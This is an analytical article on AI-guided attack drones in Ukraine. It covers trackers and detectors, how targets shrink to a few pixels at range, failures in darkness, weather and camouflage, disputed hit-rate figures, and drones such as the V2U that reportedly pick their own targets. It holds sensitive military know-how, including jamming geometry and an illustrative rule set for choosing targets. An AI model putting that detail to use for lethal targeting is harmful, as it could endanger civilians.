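The tracker's closest civilian equivalent is a camera's predictive focus, which keeps a moving subject sharp after the photographer has picked it. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this feature, found on any decent digital camera, with locking a drone onto a target. Skydio first developed its tracking software for consumer drones in 2014, used it to film athletes, and later adapted it for military use.

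A drone can steer using the same information a camera uses to move its lens, the subject's position. CSIS watched a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules. The pilot found a moving truck on the screen and flipped one switch, and a red square closed around the truck. One algorithm then followed the truck in the picture and another flew the drone, while a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline. On a rival system, the pilot can still adjust the drone's aim toward a weaker part of the target, as long as the radio link holds.

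Early versions locked onto a set of pixels. If a truck drove into shade, its pixels changed and the lock could fail. According to the company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, its newer software still recognizes a vehicle as it passes through shadows or a treeline. To do this, a tracker has to be trained on what vehicles look like, which makes it more like a detector. It can find its target again after losing it, but it may instead follow a similar vehicle.

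### Detection

A detector's bounding boxes can go to a pilot's screen, to a tracker, or directly to the code that steers the drone. In the last case, software picks the target. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) describes such an attack.

The list of objects a detector can recognize matters as much as its accuracy. CSIS describes a Ukrainian kit called ZIR whose software can identify infantry, artillery and tanks, and also civilian cars and minivans. There is an obvious military reason to include civilian vehicles, since soldiers on both sides travel in them. But a detector can correctly identify a minivan that a soldier may not lawfully attack.

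### What changes from the civilian version

Developers retrain free models on battle footage without changing the method of detection, but the footage has limits. Bondar, the CSIS researcher, told the Kyiv Independent that most of Ukraine's enormous store of footage came from cheap analogue cameras. She said software trained on it can tell a tank from a person, but nobody has worked out how to tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

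Developers also shrink the model to fit the onboard computer, and Ukrainian companies replace their models often. A small model can be very good at recognizing the vehicles and landscape it was trained on, but it generalizes less well when the front moves or the season changes.

The largest change is in how the output is used. A photo program can show three possible matches and let the user choose, but an autopilot needs one direction, many times a second. Reducing the output to one direction discards the uncertainty. Once a bounding box passes the confidence threshold, a score of 0.55 produces the same turn as a score of 0.95.

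Tracking errors can also reinforce themselves, unlike a camera's focusing error, which a photographer can fix by taking another picture. If a tracker slips from a truck to the wall behind it, the drone turns toward the wall. This puts the wall nearer the centre of the next frame and the truck nearer the edge, which makes it harder for the tracker to recover.

### Seven pixels at 500 metres

A distant vehicle fills only a few pixels of a drone's camera image. If the image is 640 pixels wide and covers a 60-degree field of view, each degree gets about 10.7 pixels. A vehicle 6 metres long, seen from the side at 500 metres, spans about 0.7 degrees, or 7 pixels. At 100 metres it spans 3.4 degrees, or 37 pixels. An ordinary lens, which projects the scene onto a flat sensor, gives nearer 33 in the middle of the image, but this doesn't change the argument. Suppose the drone flies straight at the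 vehicle at 25 metres per second.

| Distance | Width of the vehicle in the picture | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 4 pixels | 40 seconds |
| 500 m | 7 pixels | 20 seconds |
| 300 m | 12 pixels | 12 seconds |
| 100 m | 37 pixels | 4 seconds |
| 50 m | 73 pixels | 2 seconds |

An object that measures only seven pixels by about three looks like a smudge. A tracker can follow it if it stands out from the field around it, but the picture contains very little detail to identify it. A red cross one metre wide, painted on the side of an ambulance, would be about one pixel wide at 500 metres and six at 100. A tank's gun barrel would be a quarter of a pixel thick at 500 metres and barely more than one at 100.

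Researchers commonly class an object as small if its bounding box covers fewer than 1,024 pixels (32 × 32). If the vehicle is 2.5 metres high, its box covers only about 560 pixels at 100 metres. It stops counting as small at roughly 75 metres, three seconds before impact.

A better camera increases these distances. With a sensor 4,000 pixels wide, the same vehicle would span 46 pixels at 500 metres, but the sensor costs more and the computer has to search far more pixels. A narrower lens also enlarges the vehicle but shows less ground. CSIS reports that Ukrainian target recognition now works at about 1 kilometre on average in combat and at up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. The camera in the example would show the vehicle only 4 pixels wide at 1 kilometre, so either those systems have sharper or narrower views, or "recognition" includes locking onto objects that the software could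 not identify.

The time column matters for human control. Drone pilots work with signal delays of two to three seconds, according to CSIS. At 500 metres, a supervisor has plenty of time to call off the attack, but the picture shows hardly any detail that might change their mind. By 100 metres, more detail is visible but only four seconds remain, and the delay leaves one or two of them to look, decide and press a button.

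Jamming makes this worse. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. The drone in the example would enter that zone 8 to 12 seconds before impact, when the vehicle is 12 to 18 pixels wide. The supervisor could lose the picture while the vehicle is still too small to recognize.

The example is unfavourable in some ways, because a drone can circle and look before it dives, and some drones trail an optical fibre that a jammer cannot affect. More important, a pilot who marks a target may already know about it from another source, perhaps a reconnaissance drone with a better camera that has been watching it for an hour. The seven pixels don't contain that information, so software that chooses a target from the drone's own camera lacks it.

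### Darkness and weather

Developers usually report a detector's accuracy on clear pictures. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) measured how accuracy changes in bad conditions, using three detectors that look for missing people from the air. It tested them on two standard collections of daylight photographs, altered to imitate rain, smoke, dust, failing light and other conditions at three strengths. It set each detector's threshold beforehand on clear pictures, as a team in the field would have to.

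On one of the collections, even in the heaviest simulated rain, the detectors missed at most 11 per cent of the people they had found in clear pictures. At less than a twentieth of the original exposure, equivalent to a dim dusk, none of the three found anyone in either collection. On 300 real night photographs from drones, they found 2 of the 759 people.

These detectors were trained only on daylight pictures, so the result does not show how well drones in general can see at night. Many carry thermal cameras, which can also be used for visual navigation. In *Lights Out*, Allen and Greeff (2026) matched thermal pictures from 6.5 kilometres of night flights with a three-dimensional map built during the day. The position estimates were off by about 2 metres after correction for a constant offset. Large errors still occurred, mostly where the software could not clearly tell one kind of surface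 from another.

The look of a picture also doesn't predict how well a detector will work. Simulated smoke and dust removed almost the same amount of contrast, yet one detector found 39 per cent of the people through smoke and 6 per cent through dust. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also stress that the detector gives no sign of this failure, because its output is the same for a frame full of people it has missed as for an empty one. If an attack drone's detector misses the target, the drone is wasted. If it misses people standing next to the target, the strike could kill them, and a supervisor could not tell from an empty list of detections that they were there.

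Darkness does less harm once a tracker has its target. *AE-UAV* (2026) tested detectors and trackers on following one drone from another, and found that lighting had a fairly mild effect on the best trackers. The leading one scored 62 per cent with the lights off, its best result under any lighting. This is probably because a tracker searches only near the target's last position, while a detector has to search the whole picture, where night-time noise produces false candidates. The test used a camera that registers changes in brightness, so the figure may not carry over to ordinary video, though the explanation should still apply.

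Weather can also obscure the lens. During a test in western Ukraine attended by a Kyiv Independent reporter, light rain blurred the camera of a small attack drone that was looking for a parked car. The drone wandered off course for some 20 minutes before it corrected itself. The operators left the controls alone, which was safe because the training field was empty.

### Hidden targets and look-alikes

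A tracker has more trouble when something hides its target. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) shows two typical failures of Meta's well-known tracker SAM 2.1. In one video, the tracker switched to another zebra when something partly hid the one it was following. In another, something completely hid the bus it was following, and the tracker did not find the bus again when it came back into view.

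*VL-UniTrack* (2026) compared seven trackers on a test set that includes videos in which the target disappears completely behind something. On those videos, the trackers scored between 0.40 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the tracker's box fits the target. The best tracker could also use a second camera on the ground, which an attack drone would not normally have.

### Camouflage, decoys and unfamiliar scenes

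The other failures occur because the images a detector receives in use differ from its training pictures. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on similar pictures but 56.8 on camouflaged vehicles, using a measure that combines finding a vehicle with naming it correctly. Branches lowered the score more than nets did. The pictures were close-ups from the ground in which a person could generally still see the vehicle clearly, so the detector mainly had trouble telling one type from another. The task is presumably harder from a drone several hundred metres away.

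Chapple (2026), in *Камуфляж «зебри»* ("'Zebra' camouflage"), reports that Russian forces use striped patterns to try to confuse Ukrainian drones. The stripes can work if the drone's software wasn't trained on them, but probably only until developers add striped vehicles to the next round of training. Training pictures also matter in fog. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) summarizes research showing that including bad weather in the training pictures generally helps detection more than cleaning up a foggy picture first.

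Decoys such as inflatable tanks exploit a detector's reliance on appearance. CSIS says recognition software can spot decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the software's most pressing problems. Both claims may be true of different decoys. Adding a heat source to a decoy, or making it a closer copy of the real vehicle, could fool software that detected the earlier version a month before.

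Some failures have no obvious cause. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) had a general-purpose model sort 289 cut-out pictures of vehicles, taken from three public videos of the war in Ukraine, into types such as military truck and self-propelled gun. It was right 81 per cent of the time on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third. The researchers had not trained the model specially for this task, but the task was still easier than a drone's because the vehicles had already been found and cut out. They put the differences down to video quality, but anyone who had tested the model only on the first two videos would have expected it to work on the third.

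More testing helps, but it cannot cover every case. Alblas and colleagues point out that the number of possible pictures is practically unlimited, and that engineers cannot inspect a model to see where it separates one class from the next. They can only test it on a finite set of examples. A company that builds on somebody else's free model may not know which pictures it was trained on.

### The wrong truck

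Mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one is the failure with the worst consequences, and how often it happens depends on the mix of vehicles in the area as well as on the detector. The Molfar Intelligence Institute remarks that even a 25 per cent error rate would not matter much to an attacker, because large numbers of cheap drones make up for it. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 75 per cent of military trucks and 75 per cent of civilian ones. Over a stretch of front with 180 military trucks and 20 civilian ones, it would label 135 of the military trucks and 5 of the civilian ones as military, so about one in 28 of the trucks it labels military would be civilian.

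On a road well behind the front, with 20 military trucks and 180 civilian ones, the same detector would label 15 of the military trucks correctly and 45 of the civilian trucks wrongly. Three out of four of the trucks it labelled military would be civilian, yet a manufacturer could still quote the same 75 per cent accuracy for both places. Sending more drones would destroy more of the 15 military trucks and more of the 45 civilian ones.

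## Why have most developers automated one function at a time?

The danger of hitting the wrong truck is greatest when software chooses the target, but most Ukrainian drones with image software leave that choice to a pilot. The software does one job, usually steering the drone over the last stretch of flight. In a March 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar describes this as normal practice. A company perfects one function, sells it as a module, and moves on to the next. Bondar found that this approach grew out of competition with Russia, market pressure and foreign export controls, among other things, rather than a ministry's plan.

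### Why steering came first

An FPV drone is most likely to lose its radio link during its final approach, when the pilot needs it most. Suppose a pilot is 10 kilometres from a tank that carries a jammer. When the drone is 200 metres from the tank, it is about 50 times closer to the jammer than to the pilot. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so if the two transmitters are equally strong, the jamming reaches the drone about 2,500 times as strongly as the pilot's commands. Hills or buildings may also block the pilot's signal altogether as the drone descends to attack.

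DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, cites a New York Times estimate that jamming makes roughly 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones crash before they reach their targets. The rate can't be that high in every unit, because operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots succeed on 30 to 50 per cent of their missions. But losses to jamming explain why developers started with terminal guidance, which lets the pilot mark the target from outside the jammer's range and the drone continue towards it if the link then fails.

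Terminal guidance doesn't help a drone that meets jamming before its final approach. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) includes a 2024 complaint from the head of a Ukrainian drone company that Russian forces were placing jammers along the front line rather than beside their targets, which made it hard to stay in contact with a drone after launch. Developers dealt with this problem separately. CSIS describes a widely used module, the VGI-9, that has a cruise control as well as a target lock. When jamming starts, the pilot switches on the cruise control, and the drone holds its height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming.

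Developers also had an alternative to automation in drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of an event held that May, Bondar said that AI was "really hard" and that Ukrainian developers had come up with something much simpler, a drone that trails such a cable. Manufacturers claim ranges of up to 40 or 50 kilometres. The spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive, but the pilot gets a better picture than by radio and keeps control until impact.

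### Why the other steps waited

Automating a whole attack is much harder than automating part of one, because errors accumulate. Suppose software has to navigate, search, identify, select and steer, and does each correctly nine times in ten. If the errors are independent, it gets all five right on only 59 per cent of flights. If the software only steers, its errors affect one flight in ten, and a pilot handles the other tasks and can often see when something has gone wrong.

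The parts also have to work together. Brian Streem runs Vermeer, an American company that makes visual navigation units for Ukrainian drones. He says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that the neural network is one piece and 35 other things also need to work well. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the Ukrainian guidance company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that his company was not pursuing full autonomy. He said Tesla had spent ten years and enormous resources on self-driving cars without producing one that people could be sure of.

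Small computers also lead designers to automate one function at a time. According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, Ukrainian developers first planned one huge platform that would do everything, but slowly realized that small models were cheaper and easier to train and update. A defence ministry team that analyses drone footage also found small models more accurate, as long as each handled only one kind of footage. Following a marked truck is a similarly narrow task, much narrower than deciding which object in a valley to attack. The pilot can make that decision without adding weight to the drone.

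Some evidence also suggests that pilots are still better at spotting targets. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military's drone branch, told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets in battlefield tests that sharp-eyed pilots could spot, even though developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. He expected the software to improve with time. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, said the next version of its model would match the very best pilots. The officer has less commercial interest in the comparison, but neither man gave test results that would settle it.

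### What the hit-rate figures can show

Bondar found that these modules raise the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. She adds that a unit can often achieve its objective with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. News reports have widely repeated both figures.

The hit rates come from interviews. Bondar writes that several people from different military organizations and companies agreed that they were correct. She gives no count of flights and describes no trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without guidance. The companies had an obvious interest in a large improvement, and people in a small industry may agree on a figure because they heard it from each other.

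The figure for drones per target is probably not separate evidence, because someone could have calculated it from the hit rate. If it takes eight or nine drones to hit a target, the hit rate is 11 to 12.5 per cent, and if it takes one or two, the rate is at least 50 per cent.

The size of the improvement also depends on the starting hit rate. A rise to 75 per cent is slightly less than a doubling for a skilled pilot who already hits with 40 per cent of drones, but a fivefold improvement for a beginner at 15 per cent. GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* reports a forecast by Max Makarchuk, a Ukrainian official, that AI will raise the rate from between 30 and 50 per cent to 80 per cent. The best units probably received the modules first, and if so, comparing their results with the average pilot's would credit the software with some of the pilots' skill.

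The hit rate also depends on which flights people count. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 50 crash or find nothing, and the pilots lock the other 50 onto targets and hit 40. The hit rate is 80 per cent of locks but only 40 per cent of launches. Bondar doesn't say which rate her interviewees meant. She does say that they counted a drone as precise enough if it struck within a "reasonable" radius, meaning it would probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the armour was weakest. Some of those hits presumably left the tank able to drive.

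Much of this uncertainty makes little difference to a buyer. Bondar told the May 2025 event that FPV drones cost about $200 to $1,000. The table divides the cost of one drone by its chance of a hit, using $500 for the drone and $70, a typical price, for a guidance module.

| Hit rate without module | Hit rate with module | Cost per hit without | Cost per hit with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 75% | $3,333 | $760 |
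| 40% | 75% | $1,250 | $760 |
| 40% | 50% | $1,250 | $1,140 |
| 40% | 45% | $1,250 | $1,267 |

The module adds 14 per cent to the price, so it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by more than 14 per cent of its old value, for example from 40 to 46 per cent. An army would be sensible to buy it even if the true benefit were a small fraction of what Bondar's interviewees described, so brisk sales are weak evidence for the 70 to 80 per cent figure.

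### The Fourth Law's module

The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company whose truck-tracking demonstration CSIS watched, shows how the step-by-step approach works as a business. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who had earlier founded the pet-camera company Petcube, started it in Kyiv in 2023. Its main product, the TFL-1, is a camera and a small computer board that a drone maker fits where the front camera normally goes. The module takes over for about the last 500 metres of the flight. CSIS gives the price as $50 to $100, and the Kyiv Independent as roughly $70.

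The company's performance claims have become slightly more modest. In July 2025, Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) said that the module made FPV missions two to five times as successful at a 10 to 20 per cent higher cost. *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge* (Stanislavova, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the company was claiming two to four times the success for about 10 per cent more. At $70, the module adds 10 per cent to the price of a $700 drone but 35 per cent to the price of a $200 one. Azhnyuk has also said that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent, though he called the result preliminary.

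The best public figures come from a user. Major Maksym Gromov said that his unit launched 608 Lupynis drones, a model sold with the TFL-1, in five months of 2026. About 72 per cent (436) hit their targets, and 284 of those hits were on moving vehicles or people. Resilience Media (2026) reported this from a closed event that The Fourth Law had helped to organize, so the company presumably knew his results were good when it let him present them. But he counted launches rather than locks, which removes one of the doubts about the CSIS figures. The figures still lack a comparison, since nobody has published what the same unit achieved against the same targets without guidance.

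The number of modules in use is harder to establish. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reports that equipment from The Fourth Law and its sister company, Odd Systems, is on hundreds of thousands of combat drones from over 200 manufacturers. That total includes drones that carry only a camera. Odd Systems has made hundreds of thousands of thermal cameras, according to Azhnyuk, so the number of drones with guidance could be far smaller. More than 70 military units use the guidance systems, which is a firmer figure.

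Azhnyuk told CSIS that terminal guidance was the first of five steps toward full autonomy. The second was software that drops a bomb and then hands the drone back to the pilot, who can fly it home and use it again. The third was automatic targeting, the fourth was navigation without satellite signals, and the fifth was take-off and landing. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that the bombing module, the TFL-2, came out in 2025.

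The later steps have taken longer than Azhnyuk hoped. In July 2025 the Kyiv Independent reported the company's forecast that its drones could work on their own by the end of that year. A few months later he told the same newspaper that full autonomy was possible in one-off demonstrations but not yet in mass deployment. In December 2026 Stanislavova still described a system that steers a drone after the pilot picks the target.

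### The Bumblebee

The Bumblebee automates more of the attack but also leaves the choice of target to the pilot. It is a small quadcopter from Perennial Autonomy, an American company that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded under the name Project Eagle. C. J. Chivers followed its use for The New York Times in *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). The drone's software draws green squares around soldiers, vehicles and bunkers, often before the pilot has noticed them. The pilot chooses one, and the drone attacks it.

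Chivers watched a crew use a Bumblebee against a warehouse near the Russian border after jammers had stopped two ordinary drones. The pilot locked the Bumblebee onto the building and flipped a switch. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit an outside wall. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed anyone inside. Terminal guidance is meant for situations like this, though one attack is little evidence of how often it works.

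The usual figure for that, a direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent, comes from the manufacturer's sales pamphlet. In it, the manufacturer also claims more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, and pilots told Chivers that they had flown thousands more since. In April 2026 a source close to the company confirmed that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces had been sent tens of thousands of Bumblebees, according to Rozouvan (2026) in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*. It is unclear how many have flown.

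The Bumblebee's price is not public. Janes' *Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts* (2026) reports that an American officer declined to give one in July 2026 because negotiations were continuing. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* puts the price of the same company's larger Hornet, a winged attack drone, at $6,000, but the two aircraft are too different for that to indicate much about the Bumblebee's price.

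Independent observers have described the Bumblebee less favorably than the pamphlet does. Janes watched American soldiers use the second version against other drones and saw it lock onto a target, then lose it. An operator explained that the software was worse at picking out a drone against trees than against the sky. The first version had no night camera. Still, a Ukrainian pilot who had tested 15 drones with terminal guidance told Chivers that the Bumblebee was the best of them.

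### The June 2025 verdict and what followed

On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI drones at scale. It considered talk of an immediate revolution premature, and it had good reasons. A video from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". Both armies were putting their effort into fibre-optic drones.

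However, the verdict covered both machine learning and AI, which the institute treated as separate things. It used "machine learning" for software that performs set tasks, such as locking onto a target, and "AI" for software that can, among other things, select targets by itself. Most engineers would treat machine learning as a branch of AI, so readers could easily assume that a judgement about the two together applied to either one alone.

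Terminal guidance spread quickly after that. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics had supplied more than 50,000 of its Underdog modules by the end of 2025, according to The New York Times. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets in Russia in the three months to September 2026, most of them with AI guidance, according to a defence source cited in Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026). 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026) ("Ukrainian FPV drone with AI has learned to attack even after losing its link") reports that in July 2026 an FPV drone with a built-in TFL-1 completed codification, the official registration of a weapon for military supply.

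These are large numbers, but Ukraine was already building nearly two million drones a year in 2024. Bondar estimated in 2025 that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year. It evidently fell short, because Major Gromov said in September 2026 that reaching half would transform the battlefield.

The institute's judgement has held up better on software that selects targets. Its analyst Kateryna Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that both sides were increasingly using machine vision, but automatic decision-making was "still missing". Russia's V2U may be an exception. The institute's own June 2025 paper describes a Russian drone, apparently the V2U, that reportedly selects its own targets.

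### The case for going slowly

Testing is easier when only one thing changes. Chivers watched NORDA test its target lock on a car whose driver was trying to get away. The pilot marked the car, took his hands off the controls, and took over again when the drone came too close. If the drone had missed, the engineers would have known that the steering or the tracker was at fault. If it had also found and selected the car, a miss would have had many more possible causes. Feedback from the front can be just as specific, and Bumblebee's developers used it to make software updates that crews downloaded.

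Leaving the choice of target to a pilot also spares a company some legal trouble. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, as CSIS notes, so a manufacturer can't be sure what rules a self-targeting drone would have to meet. American policy doesn't ban such weapons but requires senior officials to review them. Perennial Autonomy has reason to care about that review because it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $500 million in May 2026, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Awards $500M to Perennial Autonomy for Counter-Drone Interceptors Proven in Ukraine* (2026). A source close to the company told Janes that it had "intentionally" built the Bumblebee not to be fully autonomous. The company may have had both principled and commercial reasons for that decision.

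Soldiers also have to trust a weapon that flies over their own positions. Sources told Euromaidan Press that many Ukrainians, and even some Russians, were wary of drones that might attack their own side by mistake. A pilot who picks the target and watches the first part of the dive can learn to trust the steering without having to trust the software to tell friend from enemy.

### One pilot, one drone

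The strongest complaint about terminal guidance is that it saves hardly any labour. A pilot often flies the drone for more than 20 minutes before the final approach. The software then flies the last 500 metres, which take about 20 seconds, or less than 2 per cent of the flight. The pilot can still launch only about three drones an hour.

More of those three will hit, and the pilots need less skill. A Ukrainian soldier told Chivers that the Bumblebee at first needed a professional pilot but could now fly with a "newbie". That helps an army short of good pilots more than one short of people altogether, and Ukraine has about one soldier for every three on the Russian side. When Russian soldiers advance in large numbers, some get away in the gaps between drones. Azhnyuk believes full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100".

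Developers can achieve much of the saving without letting software choose targets, however. Sine Engineering's Pasika system launches drones, flies them to a waiting area and keeps them hovering there. One pilot can manage dozens of drones this way, then take control of each in turn to attack. If each attack takes two minutes of the pilot's time, the pilot can carry out 30 an hour instead of three. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes software from another company, Swarmer, that lets a small group of drones settle which attacks first and when. GZERO Media reports that people approve the strikes.

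The shortage of pilots is a reason to automate navigation and waiting. Most companies automated terminal guidance first because jamming was the more urgent problem. Systems that navigate and wait on their own still need a working link when somebody has to look at the video and choose a target. If the enemy jams the waiting area, a pilot with 30 drones there can't attack with any of them. Only fibre-optic cable or software that selects its own target would solve this problem.

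### Do small steps lead to full autonomy by themselves?

Critics of autonomous weapons worry that an army could end up with drones that choose their own targets without ever having decided to, because each step looks like a modest improvement to a weapon already in use. Software takes over steering, then navigation, then highlighting targets, until the pilot only has to click on one, and then jamming stops that click from reaching the drone.

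X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, first trained software to find and hit stationary objects such as oil tanks. It then developed quadcopters that, its founder told Chivers, can attack Russian soldiers with or without a person in the loop. A pilot can call off an attack the software has chosen, but only while the link to the drone works. Chivers could not establish whether any of these drones had found and attacked targets without a person in the loop.

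The pilot can also formally keep the choice of target but have little basis for making it. NORDA's first modules worked from 400 metres and its later ones from 2,000. A vehicle that spans seven pixels at 500 metres would span about two at 2,000. NORDA gives the pilot a magnified window, and the pilot may have information from a reconnaissance drone. Without such help, the pilot would see the target only as a dot.

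But the history of these companies shows developers deciding how much to automate. The Fourth Law and X-Drone set out to automate more of the attack and said so. Sine Engineering and Perennial Autonomy chose to stop, although they had most of the same technology available. Nor did technical progress carry The Fourth Law smoothly from one step to the next, since its automatic targeting was still not ready for mass use two years after Azhnyuk founded the company. Even the final step tends to be a visible, planned event, as in the reported "Terminator" test that Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed in August, in which the machine rather than a person made the final decision to attack.

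The worry is more convincing if it is about who decides whether a drone may choose its own targets. An engineer who writes software for a drone that highlights targets has to specify what it does if the link fails before the pilot has picked one. The drone can fly home, crash in a field, or attack the object with the highest score. With the last option, the drone chooses its own target whenever the enemy jams it before the pilot has chosen. A company could add that option in a routine update, and a unit commander could switch it on, without a minister or a lawyer considering whether to allow it.

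## What changes when the drone picks its own target?

Over the last few hundred metres, a self-targeting drone can work the same way as one with terminal guidance. A tracker follows an object, and other software steers toward it. But no pilot has marked the object, so the crew has to give the drone instructions for choosing a target before launch. The table shows an invented mission for a drone that hunts vehicles.

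| Instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| Search area | A rectangle of 2 by 3.5 kilometres |
| Target classes | Tank, artillery piece, military truck |
| Threshold | A score of at least 0.7 in eight frames out of ten |
| Choosing between several | Tanks first, then artillery, then trucks; the nearest of each |
| If nothing qualifies | Crash in open ground when the battery runs low |
| If the radio link fails | Carry on |

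The rule for choosing a target can determine who is killed. Suppose the detector identifies a tank with a score of 0.72 and mislabels a tractor as a military truck with a score of 0.91. The rule in the table sends the drone at the tank, but a rule that picks the highest score sends it at the tractor.

Searching also creates more chances for error than following. Russia's V2U cruises at 60 kilometres an hour for up to an hour, according to Militarnyi. If it spends half an hour reaching the area, it has 30 kilometres of flight left to search. From 200 metres up, a camera with a 60-degree view pointing straight down covers a strip about 230 metres wide, so the drone could search about 7 square kilometres. If its detector mistakes something harmless for a target once in every 10 square kilometres, on average, the drone would have about an even chance of making at least one such mistake on a full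 search. Checking several frames removes momentary errors, but it doesn't help with a tractor that looks like a truck in all of them.

### When the difference is a setting

None of this needs extra hardware if the drone already carries a computer that can run a detector. The Molfar Intelligence Institute argues that systems that propose targets to an operator could take the last step, attacking those targets without an operator, using existing hardware and software.

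A rule set by the user could determine whether the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, picks its own target. In normal use, according to Sari, the pilot picks a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb, and recognition software finds that target on the approach. Rafael says the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb that can't find its assigned target may attack something else. The company has mentioned automatic choice of a second target as a possible upgrade.

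Some drones with terminal guidance can't simply be switched to picking their own targets, because they use a cheap module that only follows a patch of pixels and has no detector to turn on. Molfar makes a similar distinction between small boards of the Raspberry Pi type, which can handle visual navigation and follow a marked target, and the Nvidia Jetson Orin, which can also find and classify targets.

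### The V2U and its successors

The DIU announced in June 2025 that the V2U's key feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets", as Hubina reported. The drone's hardware is consistent with that description but doesn't prove it. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* explains that the drone could use its camera and Jetson to navigate by stored pictures, and also to find targets if developers have trained the software well enough. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), Russian forces have reportedly flown the drone in groups of two to about six.

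The V2U also has a two-way link over mobile-phone networks, so a person could supervise it wherever it has a signal. The DIU's statement doesn't show how often Russian crews let the software choose the target. In September 2025, V2Us reportedly injured people at a market. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes this as harm caused by an AI system. But that classification relies on news articles that described the drones as choosing their own targets, so it adds no independent evidence.

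By September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, now an adviser to President Zelensky, had identified a new version of the Molniya as a second such drone. The Russian state outlet RT quoted him as saying that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in this technology and that its software could recognize a soldier by his weapon. A month earlier, RT had reported a Russian commander's claim that drones near Lyman were picking out Ukrainian uniforms. Ukrainian investigators believe software also chose the target in a July 2026 attack that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

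The claim about uniforms is harder to believe than the one about weapons. The V2U's image sensor is about 4,000 pixels wide. With a 60-degree field of view, a soldier half a metre across would span about 19 pixels at 100 metres. That might be enough to detect a rifle held across the body, but hardly enough to tell one army's camouflage from another's, especially under mud. The image would show more detail at closer range, but even at cruising speed the V2U would cover the last 100 metres in six seconds.

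### The attack on Kyiv

On 2 December 2026 Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones during the day, nearly all toward Kyiv, according to Ukrainian Air Force figures in 24 Канал. The attack killed nine people and injured nearly 50. According to the Ukrainian outlet Focus, Beskrestnov wrote that Ukraine was jamming satellite navigation and radio control over the city, and that the drones were therefore relying on autonomous guidance and striking practically anywhere.

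"Autonomous guidance" could mean several things here. The drones may have flown to fixed coordinates by visual navigation, and missed. Their software may have searched the city for a certain kind of object. Or they may have dived when their navigation failed, without choosing a target. Molfar reports that Russia fits a visual navigation module called Susanin to its Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones, but such a module doesn't by itself enable a drone to choose its target.

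According to Vlasti.net's summary of a Financial Times report, Beskrestnov said that a jammed drone's standard program keeps it looking for a target while it has fuel, but that a different algorithm makes it strike anywhere. Only the drone that keeps looking picks its own target. The other may be just as deadly, and no advance in recognition software would make it lawful to program a weapon to hit a random part of a city.

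The timing of the attack is a small clue. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who believes that Russia attacked in daylight partly to calibrate optical guidance. Cameras work better by day, but more people are also in the streets then, so a wish to frighten them would explain the timing equally well.

### What governments permit

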